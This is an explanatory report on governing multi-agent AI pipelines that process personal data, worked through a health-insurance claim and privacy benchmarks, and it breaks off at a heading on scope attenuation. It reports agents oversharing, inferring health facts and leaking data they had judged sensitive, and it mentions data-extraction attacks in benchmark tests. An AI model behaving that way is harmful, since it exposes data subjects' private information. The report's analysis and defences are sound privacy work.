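# Governance risks of AI agents that spawn other agents and process personal data

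## What an agent pipeline is and where personal data enters it

An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools and memory and chooses its own steps towards a goal. The model produces text, and the tools are ordinary software such as a customer database, a mailbox or a web browser. Several agents can work on one task. One agent, called the orchestrator, divides the task among sub-agents, which do the work and report back. This arrangement is called an agent pipeline, and a run is one execution of it, from the first instruction to the last action.

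Much of the office work an organisation might give a pipeline involves information about people, as in insurance claims, job applications, patient files and complaints. During a run, the agents copy this information into messages, look up more of it and send some of it elsewhere, often without anyone checking the individual steps. Someone therefore has to decide which data each agent may see and what it may do with it, where the pipeline must wait for a person, what to keep in the logs, and who is responsible for the outcome. These decisions make up the governance of the pipeline, and they depend on technical details such as what text one agent passes to the next.

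### How a single agent works

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as querying a database or sending an email. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and returns the updated record to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit the developers set.

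A model's context is the text it is processing at any one time, including whatever a tool returns. If an agent needs a customer's date of birth and the database returns the customer's whole file, all of it enters the context, and the model can repeat any part of it in a later tool call.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidelines from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), treats calls to internet services as partial outputs of the system. These calls can contain personal data, and they go to whoever runs the service rather than to the user, so the user and the organisation may never notice them. For example, if an agent searches the web for a rare diagnosis together with the name of a small town, the search company has the query before the agent has produced any answer.

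Memory is an addition too, since a language model retains nothing between uses on its own. The AEPD divides memory into working memory, which an agent uses for its tasks, and logs, which record how the system ran. Short-term working memory covers the current run. Long-term, or persistent, memory is kept for later runs and may hold facts about a user, examples of tasks that went well, or rules for doing them. When people say that an agent "learns", they usually mean that this store has grown. The model itself has not changed, although a provider may separately use the data for training. Treating logs as memory seems right, because a log of everything the model received includes any personal data in that input.

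### How an orchestrator hands out work

The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI sell software that lets one agent start others, and their developer documentation explains in detail how this works. Starting a new sub-agent while the task is running is called spawning. The orchestrator's model does this through an ordinary tool call. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide to a test version of the feature, describes six such actions: the model can create a sub-agent with a first task, send it a message, give it more work, wait for it, interrupt it, or list the existing agents.

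The orchestrator reads the task, breaks it into parts and writes a prompt for each sub-agent. In the toolkit that Anthropic offers to developers, a sub-agent normally starts with none of the orchestrator's conversation, and the prompt is the only content the orchestrator passes down. The orchestrator writes this prompt during the run, and its wording determines how much personal data it passes on with the task. The exception is a "fork", a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. In recent versions, the model can start a fork without any set-up by the developer. Personal data can also reach sub-agents through shared files. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide for agent sessions covers a product in which the orchestrator and its sub-agents share one file system when they have files to work on, so a document that one of them saves is available to the others.

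Each sub-agent then runs its own loop with its own tool calls. In Anthropic's toolkit, only the sub-agent's final message returns to the orchestrator, which may shorten it further when merging the results into one answer. This can help privacy, since a sub-agent can read forty files and return one line. But a person who reads the final answer sees almost nothing of how the agents reached it unless they also open the separate transcript files, where the details are kept.

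Sub-agents can have their own sub-agents. Anthropic warns developers that one prompt can grow into a tree of agents, and lets them cap the tree's depth, the number of agents running at once and spending. OpenAI's test version allows three sub-agents to be active at once by default, but has no fixed limit on depth or on the total over a run. According to OpenAI's *Subagents* page, Codex, the company's programming agent, spawns sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks, and by default those sub-agents cannot spawn more. Codex can also take a table and start one worker per row, which for a table of insurance claims would mean one agent per claimant.

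Most of these products are for programmers. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on 16 March 2026 that the sub-agent pattern is "widely supported in coding agents now" (Willison, 2026). A company can use the same toolkits to build a pipeline for claims or job applications, but their defaults come from work that mostly involves source code, and a default that is harmless there may be poor for medical reports.

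### Fixed workflows and model-planned ones

In a fixed workflow, people write the steps in advance. A language model may do the work within a step, such as summarising a letter, but ordinary code determines which step comes next. In a model-planned pipeline, the model breaks up the task during the run, so nobody knows beforehand how many sub-agents there will be or what each will receive. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* makes the same distinction between predefined code paths and agents that control their own process.

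Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers a middle case. The model can write a script that sets out which sub-agents to start and in what order, and separate software then runs the script. The company describes the choice as one of "who holds the plan" (Anthropic). Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes tens to hundreds of sub-agents in one session. People can read, approve, save and rerun a script, which is a real advantage over a plan that the model makes up turn by turn. But the script fixes which agents start, not what each does within its own loop. The screen for approving the plan also never appears when a company has built the toolkit into its own software. Permission rules or the company's own approval code then determine whether the workflow starts. An insurer's pipeline would work this way.

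An organisation can document in advance which personal data goes to each step of a fixed workflow, but for a model-planned one it can document only what is possible. The AEPD asks organisations to ensure that a pipeline carries out all the necessary subtasks, and only those, in a suitable order. This can be checked once for a fixed workflow, but the result may change between runs of a model-planned one. The AEPD explains that a difference of one word fragment in the model's output, or a delay in a reply, can lead the agents to take different steps. It also notes that models divide tasks according to patterns in their training data, and might mix the administrative procedures of two countries.

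The argument for letting the model plan is that real tasks are irregular, and a fixed workflow stops or misfires when it meets a document its designers did not foresee. This is a fair argument for unusual claims but a much weaker one for routine claims. OpenAI itself advises against using its multi-agent feature when the developer needs a fixed, predictable order of execution.

### The legal terms

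Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Identification can be indirect, so a policy number is still personal data after someone deletes the name next to it. The data subject is the person the data is about. Special category data is personal data with extra legal protection, such as data on health, religion or sexuality. A controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor is an organisation that processes it on a controller's behalf.

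The first of these definitions, that of personal data, has been under discussion in negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed in October 2026 that they want to keep the existing definition. They had yet to negotiate with the other EU institutions.

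Agents are what the AEPD calls means of processing, not any of these parties. To get past what it terms the "technological fog", the AEPD suggests taking an agent that books business trips and imagining that an office assistant or an outside travel agency did the same job with the same data. Most of the legal analysis stays the same, and whatever differs is specific to agents.

### The example: a health insurance claim

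For example, an insurer in an EU country, acting as the data controller, receives a claim from a policyholder who has had a knee operation. The claim includes a name, a policy number and a medical report from the hospital. The report is mostly about the knee, but it also mentions that the patient takes an antidepressant.

The orchestrator reads the claim and spawns a records checker, a policy reader and a letter writer. The records checker finds out whether the policy is in force and whether the insurer has already paid for this operation. The policy reader checks whether the terms cover the operation. The letter writer tells the policyholder the result. The insurer has given each agent a list of tools but lets the orchestrator write the prompts, and the orchestrator pastes the whole claim into each one.

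| Agent | What it receives | What its job needs | Tools it can call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The whole claim, then the sub-agents' findings | Policy number; the treatment, its date and cost; the findings | Read incoming claims; spawn sub-agents; record the decision |
| Records checker | The whole claim | Policy number; the treatment and its date | Search customer records and past claims |
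| Policy reader | The whole claim | Type and edition of the policy; the treatment and its date | Search policy documents |
| Letter writer | The whole claim and the findings of the other two | Name and address; the decision and the reason for it | Look up contact details; send email |

The AEPD's thought experiment is useful here. A claims manager would not photocopy a medical report for the person who types the letters, but the orchestrator does the equivalent because copying everything is the easy way to make sure that nothing is missing, and its instructions don't rule this out.

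Sending less personal data would slow the pipeline, though. The policy reader wouldn't need the name and policy number if it had the type and edition of the policy, but that information is in the customer records. The orchestrator would therefore have to wait for the records checker before starting the policy reader, instead of running both at once as it does now. An insurer that wants quick answers has some reason to keep sending the name and policy number.

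Personal data also enters the pipeline from sources other than the claim. When the records checker searches past claims under the policy number, the results may include those of a spouse or child who has no connection to the knee claim. Persistent memory may supply a note from a claim two years ago. The agents can also create personal data that nobody gave them. If a sub-agent reads about the antidepressant and writes "history of depression" in its findings, it adds a new statement about the policyholder's health, which may be false because doctors prescribe some antidepressants for chronic pain. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists the unintended use or inference of special category data among the new risks from agentic AI.

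Ordinary mistakes enter the pipeline in the same way. Suppose the records checker drops a digit from the policy number, finds nothing, and reports that there are no earlier claims. The orchestrator receives only that one line, with no record of the faulty search, so it treats the matter as settled and the insurer pays twice. The AEPD calls this compounding errors, where incomplete data is taken as complete and each later step builds on it.

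### What changes when nobody reviews each step

A clerk who opens a claim and finds a note about an antidepressant can put the page aside or ask a colleague whether it belongs there. Nobody has to plan for this, because a person is already looking at the file. In the pipeline, it happens only if the insurer has arranged it. The AEPD stresses that how much a person sees and approves is a design decision of the controller. If the insurer lets the pipeline run unattended from the claim to the letter, it has to decide in advance what the clerk and the supervisor would have decided as they worked.

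Access is the most obvious of these matters. Suppose the next medical report arrives in Portuguese. A model-planned orchestrator may well spawn a translator, which is not in the table because nobody thought of it. The translator needs the full report, but it could also be able to search customer records and send email. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* page, a sub-agent inherits all tools unless the developer lists specific ones for it. The insurer can forbid unplanned sub-agents or allow them with a short list of tools, but it has to choose before the report arrives.

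Record-keeping also has to be planned before a run, because there is no clerk to ask afterwards and the messages that reach the orchestrator leave out most of what the sub-agents did. OpenAI tells developers that the live event stream from its agent sessions is not a full transcript, and that they should use the saved history to see each sub-agent's work. If the insurer has not kept this history, it cannot find out later whether the letter writer used the line about the antidepressant.

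The ICO says that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agentic AI they develop, deploy or integrate. It adds that a system's design, including which databases and tools it can reach, affects how the law applies to it. How the duties divide between the insurer and the company that supplies the model needs a longer discussion. Within the insurer, a named employee has to approve the tool lists, and somebody must have the authority to stop the pipeline at night, because the orchestrator keeps sending letters after the claims staff have gone home.

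## How personal data spreads between agents, and how to limit it

The insurer's orchestrator pastes the whole claim into every prompt, so the line about the antidepressant reaches three sub-agents that don't need it. The GDPR's rule of data minimisation lets an organisation process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. To follow this rule, the insurer has to know where the data goes during a run and what it can withhold without making the results worse.

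### One medical report in seven channels

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes seven channels through which data moves in a pipeline. Shared memory and messages between agents are internal channels, which means the data stays inside the pipeline. The other five are tool inputs, tool outputs, logs, saved files and the final output. The hospital's report on the knee can pass through all seven in one run.

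Personal data can spread through the orchestrator's task messages and through files the agents share. Suppose the agents keep a shared notes file to avoid repeating each other's work. The records checker saves a summary there saying that the patient had a knee operation in March, takes an antidepressant and has no earlier claims. The letter writer can read this summary even if the insurer has removed unnecessary personal data from the letter writer's prompt, and so can agents in later runs if nobody deletes the file.

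Agents can send the data outside the insurer through tool inputs. When the policy reader checks whether the terms cover the operation, it may well search for "knee surgery, patient on antidepressants", because a detailed query often gives better results. Tool outputs can also add data that the agent did not request.

The logs store another copy of all this, often with the model's written reasoning, which may discuss the antidepressant even when the model leaves it out. An agent that saves its assessment as a document creates one more copy.

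Finally, the letter writer emails the policyholder a letter saying that the insurer will pay for the operation. The letter does not mention the antidepressant, so a claims manager who checks outgoing letters would find nothing wrong with it.

### When a flow of information is proper

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard framework for reasoning about what people expect of language models. Under the theory, privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting it came from, not on the information alone. Five parameters describe the flow: the sender, the recipient, the data subject, the type of information and the condition of transfer. The condition might be that the subject agreed, or that the recipient will use the information for one purpose only.

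When the hospital sends its report to the insurer, the hospital is the sender, the insurer is the recipient, the patient is the subject, and the information is medical. The condition is that the insurer uses the report to decide the claim. Most patients would expect their information to be shared this way. When the orchestrator passes the same report to the letter writer, the condition still applies, but the insurer has already decided the claim. The letter writer needs the decision and the reason for it, not the patient's medication.

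The letter-writing agent is also a sender. If the patient is the policyholder, mentioning the antidepressant in a letter to her is clumsy but tells her nothing new. But if the patient is her adult son, who is covered by the same policy, the letter reveals to her which drug he takes. A filter that looks for medical words would treat the two letters alike, because they have the same sender, recipient and wording and differ only in whom the data is about.

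The insurer can use the theory to work out what to ask about each flow, but somebody still has to know the norms. An experienced claims handler knows them without having written them down, whereas agents need them in some usable form. What agents share may also depend on what other agents do. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to share sensitive facts after they saw other agents disclose theirs. If this also happens in office pipelines, an orchestrator that pastes whole claims into its prompts could make other agents more likely to disclose personal data, as well as creating extra copies of it.

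### What AgentLeak measured

El Yagoubi and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 test scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and general corporate work. Each scenario has a task, a store of sensitive fields, and a short list of the fields the task needs. The median store holds 29 fields and the median list has three. Two specialists, such as healthcare compliance officers, rated which fields belonged on each list. Five models did every task both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The researchers counted a leak when a field outside the list appeared in a channel, word for word or paraphrased.

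In the two-agent runs, 27.2% leaked data in the final output, 46.7% in shared memory and 68.8% in messages between the agents. Overall, 68.9% leaked in at least one of these channels. The single agents leaked in 43.2% of their final outputs, so adding a worker reduced leaks in the final output, while more data leaked through memory and messages. The coordinator's prompts were also more structured, which may explain part of the reduction. Half of the scenarios included an attempt to extract data, but this made little difference, as messages leaked in 69.3% of the runs without an attack.

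Of the paper's 4,979 runs, about 3,430 leaked somewhere. In 2,076 of these, an internal channel leaked but the final output was clean, so an audit of final outputs alone would have missed about 60% of the leaking runs. For healthcare tasks, the same calculation gives about 72%. The paper says that such audits "miss 41.7% of violations", but that figure is a percentage of all runs, including those that leaked nothing.

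The models differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of outputs and 28.1% of messages, GPT-4o in 17.2% and 76.8%, and Mistral Large in 47.5% and 96.2%. An output audit would have missed almost nine in ten of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leaking runs and about half of Mistral Large's, so a clean output is poor evidence that the messages behind it were clean. The other two models were GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. All five date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

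The headline rate also depends on the set-up. When El Yagoubi and colleagues tried four popular toolkits for building agents, without attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. The paper's only explanation for the gap is the attacks in the main experiment, which cannot account for it because the rate there was 69.3% even in runs without attacks. In a smaller set of tasks for testing defences, final outputs leaked more often than internal channels (48% against 31%). I would not expect the insurer's own rate to be close to 68.8%, but a check of outgoing letters would miss many leaks at any of these rates.

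### Why other benchmarks give different rates

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In its 265 scenarios, several employees share one agent system. For each fact, the researchers recorded whether the task needs it and which employees are allowed to know it. For example, personnel staff are allowed to know about someone's medical appointment, but a colleague arranging a meeting is not.

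The arrangement closest to the insurer's has a coordinator that passes messages between the employees' agents. Here, the share of unneeded facts that surfaced in at least one of three attempts ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 57.9% for Kimi K2.5. But Sonnet 5 gathered only 55.3% of the facts the tasks needed, while Fable 5.1 gathered 82.9% and surfaced 18.1% of the unneeded ones. With every model in every arrangement, at least 79.6% of runs exposed something improperly or missed a needed fact.

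The most useful result for the insurer is that some kinds of personal facts leak much more often than others. In a single agent using GPT-5.6 Sol, Gupta and colleagues found that personal facts unrelated to the task leaked 0.2% of the time. Private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical reason why someone is busy at ten o'clock, leaked 35.7% of the time. Facts that looked relevant to the decision, but were not, leaked 42.9% of the time. The antidepressant is probably in this last group, because it appears in a medical report about a medical claim.

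Shared memory reduced leaks in messages but increased leaks to the wrong users. When the same model had both private and shared memory in a system without a coordinator, the unneeded facts in messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, partly because the agents sent fewer messages. But the rate at which facts reached the wrong users rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strict the privacy instructions were. An insurer that replaces long prompts with a shared notes file could see the same result.

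In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues studied a single office agent that searches emails, chats and calendars before writing a message, and counted only leaks in that final message. The message revealed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending on the model, and models that conveyed more of the needed content tended to leak more. GPT-5 leaked more when the user asked it to be thorough, and the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled when the user listed possible sources for it. These results matter for orchestrators because "make sure nothing is missing" is a natural instruction to give one.

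Agents can also work for different owners, as they would if the insurer's agent negotiated a bill with the hospital's. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) staged 200 negotiations, each among three to seven such agents, with private facts that affected the outcome. GPT-5 fully or partly revealed 35.1% of these facts when it wasn't told which were private, and 25.0% when it was. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives the higher figure as the rate under explicit instructions.) *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim et al., 2026) gave pairs of agents a joint task and explicit privacy rules. A run succeeded only if the agents finished the task and kept to the rules, and the best pair succeeded in 60% of runs.

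| Benchmark | Whom the agents work for | Where leaks count | What the rate is a share of | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLeak | One organisation | Final output, messages, shared memory | Runs with at least one leak | 28.1% to 96.2% (messages only) |
| PiSAs, with a coordinator | Several users of one system | Gathered information and messages | Unneeded facts that surfaced in any of three attempts | 12.5% to 57.9% |
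| CI-Work | One office worker | Final message | Cases with at least one leak | 15.8% to 50.9% |
| MAGPIE, with explicit instructions | Three to seven owners | The whole negotiation | Private facts revealed fully or partly | 25.0% to 56.0% |
| PAC-Bench | Two owners | All messages | Runs that met both the task and the privacy rules | 6% to 60% (higher is better) |

These rates measure different things. A model that revealed one of ten private facts in every run would have a leak rate of 100% if the researchers counted runs and 10% if they counted facts. CI-Work reports both measures for GPT-5, which leaked in 27.8% of cases and revealed 11.2% of the sensitive items. The tasks also differ, since a MAGPIE agent that stays silent may lose the negotiation, while the insurer's letter writer can do its job without mentioning the antidepressant.

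Researchers also had to decide what counts as improper disclosure. *AgentCIScope* (2026) criticises earlier agent benchmarks, including CI-Work, for relying mainly on disclosure rules written by hand or generated by language models. When Gupta and colleagues asked people to check their labels, the checkers agreed with 86.5% of the labels on relevance and 80.6% of the labels on who may know a fact, so some of the measured leaks are debatable. *Loose Lips* (2026) notes that the private facts in MAGPIE and PAC-Bench belong to the task at hand, so neither benchmark covers what an agent already remembers about a user.

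### Is a message inside one organisation a disclosure?

A sceptic could say that most of the leaks in AgentLeak are not leaks, because no outsider reads the messages between the agents. The orchestrator and the policy reader, for example, belong to the same insurer and may run on the same model from the same supplier.

El Yagoubi and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish sharing more data than the task needs, which raises the risk of a later breach, from an actual breach, in which data reaches someone without authorisation. Their benchmark mainly measures oversharing, and they do not claim that every case is a breach. But they argue that oversharing alone may break the GDPR on a strict reading, because data minimisation also applies inside an organisation.

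The objection also assumes that everything in the pipeline belongs to the insurer. The policy reader might be another company's product, and a monitoring firm might store the logs. In a sample of 100 AgentLeak scenarios per model, tool inputs contained data that the task did not need in 62% to 86% of cases, and logs contained such data even more often. Within the insurer, a note from a claim could turn up in an answer to a salesperson if claims handlers and sales staff share an assistant. PiSAs measures this kind of spread.

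The receiving agent can act on a message even when nobody else can read it. If the message mentions the antidepressant, a policy reader may look for an exclusion for existing illnesses and apply it to a knee operation. The patient would be worse off even though no data left the insurer.

So the objection is mostly right about confidentiality when a pipeline runs on one supplier's model, with secure logs and no shared users. An insurer in that position should start with its tool inputs. But it would still have reason to keep information about the antidepressant from any agent that helps decide the claim.

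### Passing on only the fields an agent needs

The easiest remedy is to instruct agents to protect private information, but this does little to reduce leaks through internal channels. In AgentLeak's tests, a privacy instruction reduced leaks in final outputs from 48% to 19%, but leaks in internal channels only from 31% to 29%. A filter on the final output reduced output leaks to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%, because it does not process internal messages. In CI-Work, GPT-5 leaked in 27.8% of cases without a privacy instruction and 21.3% with one, but with the instruction it also conveyed less of the needed content (81.0%, down from 93.0%).

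A stronger remedy takes the choice of what to send away from the orchestrator. The insurer could set it up like this:

1. An intake step turns the claim into named fields, such as policy number, treatment, date and cost.
2. For each sub-agent, the insurer lists the fields that its job needs.
3. The orchestrator chooses a sub-agent and a task, but does not write the claim details into the prompt.
4. Ordinary code adds the listed fields and rejects any others.

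The orchestrator should also receive only fields, not the whole medical report. If it reads the whole report and can write free text to its sub-agents, it can still tell them about the antidepressant.

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a similar idea with a program that sat between the agents and masked every field not on the list for that channel. In 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The agents completed 73.9% of their tasks, down from 78.6%, and most of the loss came from tasks in which they needed to share data. In a separate test on 50 scenarios, banning all sharing of sensitive data between agents reduced the success rate to between 35% and 65%. For routine claims, a loss of about five percentage points seems acceptable if a person handles the failures, but a total ban would make the pipeline useless.

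The masking program used correct lists that the researchers had already written. The insurer can write such lists for the three sub-agents it planned, but not for one that nobody planned, such as the translator for a Portuguese report. A cautious default is to give an unplanned sub-agent no fields until a person or a fixed rule adds some.

Agents with less data must also ask for what they lack, and they do not always do so. In PiSAs, a single agent running on Fable 5.1 with access to all the data gathered 98.7% of the needed facts. The figure fell to 82.9% when each agent held only its own user's data and had to go through a coordinator. The insurer should therefore have code stop the run if a required field is empty, so that the policy reader does not guess the date of the operation.

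### Pseudonyms and references in place of values

Some agents need to use a piece of data but don't need to know its value. The letter-writing agent has to address the policyholder, but its model can write "Dear [NAME]" and ordinary code can fill in the name just before the email goes out. The placeholder is a pseudonym, and the table that links it to the real name stays outside every agent's context, so the name does not appear in prompts or prompt logs.

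Passing a reference works in a similar way. The orchestrator sends the records checker a claim number instead of the claim, and the records checker uses a tool to fetch what it needs. This keeps the rest of the report away from the records checker only if the tool returns specific details, such as the treatment and its date, rather than the whole file. The control therefore depends on the agent's access permissions.

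The substitution is better left to code than to the model. Park and colleagues compared rules that told agents to withhold information with rules that told them to change it, for example by masking part of a value. On a privacy score from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.58 and 0.69 on the withholding rules and between 0.25 and 0.37 on the others. In a sample of failed tasks, 41% failed because an agent made up a detail that it was not allowed to share. In a claims letter, this might be a plausible but false policy number. Code can guard against this by rejecting any letter that lacks an expected placeholder.

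Personal data is harder to remove from free text. Software that searches for names and number formats can replace a policy number in a medical report, but it will usually miss a sentence about how someone feels or what medication they take. In AgentLeak's tests of leak detection, methods that relied on patterns and known markers found only 18% of leaks, because most leaks were paraphrases. Pseudonyms do not make data anonymous, since an unusual operation in a small town can still identify a patient, and the insurer can always look up who a placeholder stands for.

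### Checking each flow with PrivacyChecker

Field lists suit structured data, but a letter is free text, so a person or a system has to judge what it may contain. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often judge correctly that information is sensitive and then leak it anyway. The model tested classified private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time, yet leaked such information in 33.1% of cases. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and was almost entirely about finishing the task.

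One remedy, PrivacyChecker, is a set of instructions that makes the model apply contextual integrity before it acts. The model uses the five parameters to list each flow of information that its action might involve, then marks each flow as appropriate or not and gives a short reason. When it writes the message, it leaves out or generalises the information in any flow it rejected. The letter writer would list the decision on the claim and the medication as separate flows, and approve sharing only the decision.

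On 493 test cases, PrivacyChecker reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.06% to 8.32%, but the average helpfulness score also fell, from 2.69 to 2.45 on a 0–3 scale. Wang and colleagues also examined 36 remaining leaks by another model, DeepSeek-R1. In half of them, the model had wrongly approved the information flow. In 11, it had correctly rejected the flow but then included the information anyway. Software might catch some of these 11 by checking the final output against the list of rejected flows.

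GPT-4o's leak rate fell further, to 4.26%, when the researchers replaced the model's own list of flows with the correct one. This favours fixed workflows, because an insurer that has documented its flows in advance can do the same.

PrivacyChecker is less effective on longer tasks. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that in live tests of OpenAI's o3 with working email and note-taking tools, PrivacyChecker reduced leaks from 24.3% to 6.7% with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% with three. Gupta and colleagues later tried PrivacyChecker in PiSAs with a single agent and found a greater loss of helpfulness than the original scores suggest. The agent surfaced about 6% of unneeded facts but kept only 77.9% of the needed ones. Without PrivacyChecker, GPT-5.6 Sol had surfaced 24.8% of unneeded facts and kept 97.0% of the needed ones.

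Microsoft describes putting the check in the agent's general instructions, inside a particular tool, or in a separate tool that the agent calls before it acts. For the letter writer, the email tool seems best, because no letter can then go out unchecked. The tool that spawns sub-agents could include the same check, although Wang and colleagues measured leaks only in agents' final actions, not in hand-offs.

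The check works better when the model writes out its judgements. Without this step, GPT-4o's leak rate rose from 8.32% to 11.36%, and that of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 15.91% to 30.63%. But the written judgements go into the log, so a judgement that the letter must not mention the antidepressant adds another mention of the drug there. The insurer has to protect or shorten that part of the log if the check is to reduce the number of copies.

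### Separate agents that extract, check and write

With PrivacyChecker, one model both does the task and makes the privacy judgement. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues) divides the work among three agents. An extractor lists what happened in a meeting, a checker marks each item as private or public, and a writer produces the summary. In the test meetings, the participants discuss a secret about a colleague before the colleague joins. The summary should include the public information and leave out the secret.

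A single GPT-4o agent leaked the secret in 23.0% of its summaries and omitted public information in 12.0%. In the best version with three agents, the figures were 8.5% and 10.0%, though with wide margins of error. When Li and colleagues told a single agent to follow the same steps in order, it leaked the secret in only 2.0% of its summaries but omitted public information in 32.5%. So the main benefit of separate agents was more complete summaries. If the insurer cares more about secrecy than completeness, one agent that follows these steps may be enough.

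The results also depended on what the checker sent to the writer, and the best choice differed between models. With GPT-4o, the writer leaked in 5.0% of cases when it received everything with the private items marked, and in 15.0% when it received only what the checker considered public. A possible reason is that a secret the checker mislabels as public arrives without a warning. Llama 3.1 70B showed the opposite pattern, leaking in 24.0% of cases with the marked version and 3.0% with public items only. In all four setups, the writer could also read the meeting transcript. An insurer would have to repeat such a test whenever it changed its model.

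Li and colleagues measured leaks only in the summary, not in the messages between the three agents. If the checker labels the antidepressant "private" but still passes it on, AgentLeak would count that message as a leak. To minimise data at the hand-off, the checker has to remove the private items, and the writer must not have the original document either. This can also make summaries omit public information. With Llama in a two-agent version, in which the extractor also did the checking, leaks fell to 0.5%, but public information was missing in 47.0% of cases.

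Three agents working in sequence also take more time and computing than one, and someone has to write the extractor's categories and the checker's rules for each field of work. That seems manageable for a knee claim. The extractor could do the intake step, so that it alone reads the medical report, and the checker could compare the extracted fields with the insurer's list before the orchestrator starts. If the extractor missed the date of the operation, however, the later agents couldn't find it themselves because they wouldn't have the report.

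## How permissions pass from a user to an agent and its sub-agents

Giving a sub-agent fewer fields achieves little if it can look up the rest. The insurer's records checker might receive only a policy number, a treatment and a date, but it also has a tool that searches customer records. How much a search returns depends on the credential the tool presents to the database. This is usually an access token, which sets out what its holder may do and for how long. A token's scope is the data and actions it permits.

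Suppose a claims handler at the insurer starts the run for the knee operation. The handler can open the file of every policyholder in the region, send letters, record decisions and approve payments. The records checker needs only a small part of this access for a few minutes, and the insurer has to decide how to pass that part on.

### Three ways to give the records checker access

The simplest way to pass on the handler's permissions is to let the records checker use the handler's login. It can then open every file in the region, and the database's log will show only the handler's name, even for files the records checker opened. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, reports that agents often impersonate users like this and recommends replacing the practice.

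The insurer could instead create a service account, which belongs to the pipeline rather than to a person. If all four agents share it, the account needs enough access for all their jobs, so the records checker can read contact details that only the letter writer needs. If the insurer bars staff from opening colleagues' files, a handler could still reach those files through the pipeline, because the database checks the pipeline's permissions and not the handler's.

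A delegated token names both the handler and the records checker. The database can check what each is allowed to do, and its log can show that the records checker searched on the handler's behalf.

| Design | What the records checker can read | What the database can log about the caller |
|---|---|---|
| The handler's own login | Every file that the handler can open | The handler's name |
| Shared service account | Everything that any agent in the pipeline needs | The pipeline's name |
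| Delegated token with a narrow scope | This policy's status and past claims | The names of the handler and the records checker |

Naming both parties in a delegated token does not in itself reduce access, since the token could still cover every file in the region. Narrowing access also requires the database to offer fine-grained permissions. If its narrowest permission is "read customer records", no token can restrict the records checker to one policy. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that two widely used protocols standardise only coarse scopes: MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other.

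A service account still makes sense for runs that no employee starts, such as a nightly check for unanswered claims. In that case, each agent should have its own account.

### Token exchange and the "act" claim

OAuth is a family of standards for giving software limited access to an account without sharing a password. It relies on an authorization server, which here is part of the insurer's login system. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, added a way to trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued this as RFC 8693. For the records checker, an exchange could work like this:

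1. The handler signs in, and the authorization server issues a token that names the handler and the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator spawns the records checker. The software running the records checker sends the authorization server a subject token for the handler, whose authority it wants to use, and an actor token for the records checker. It also names the database and the scope it wants.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens against the insurer's rules, then issues a new token or refuses.
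4. The search tool presents the new token to the database.

The models don't need to read any of these tokens, so the insurer should keep them out of the agents' contexts.

The new token might contain the following fields. The standard calls them "claims", which has nothing to do with insurance claims.

```json
{
  "iss": "insurer-login",
  "aud": "claims-database",
  "sub": "handler-17",
  "scope": "policy-4471.status policy-4471.past-claims",
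  "nbf": 1796468400,
  "exp": 1796468700,
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-checker-8841",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator-8841"
    }
  }
}
```

The insurer's login system issued this token for use at the claims database. The "sub" field at the top identifies the handler, and the two long numbers set the token's lifetime to five minutes. The outer "act" field identifies the records checker, which is the current actor, and the "act" field nested inside it identifies the orchestrator, which acted before.

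Under the standard, the database must decide whether to allow the search using only the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors, including the orchestrator, are "informational only". If the insurer discovers a fault in one version of the orchestrator and wants to block every request that came through it, a database that follows the standard cannot do this by reading the nested field. The insurer has to apply the rule at the authorization server, which can refuse the exchange or issue a narrower scope.

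Other protections are optional too. If the software sends no actor token, the result is impersonation, and even if it sends both tokens, the authorization server may still issue one that doesn't name both parties. A request can also cover more than the insurer intended. Jones and colleagues explain that a token for several services grants every requested scope at each service, so a request for "read" and "send" at the database and the mail system covers both permissions at both systems. Requesting a separate token for each service is safer.

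Token exchange can reduce the scope at each step, but doesn't have to. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain of delegation doesn't itself narrow the permissions passed along it. The sample token would have the same "act" fields even if its scope covered the whole region.

### Scope attenuation

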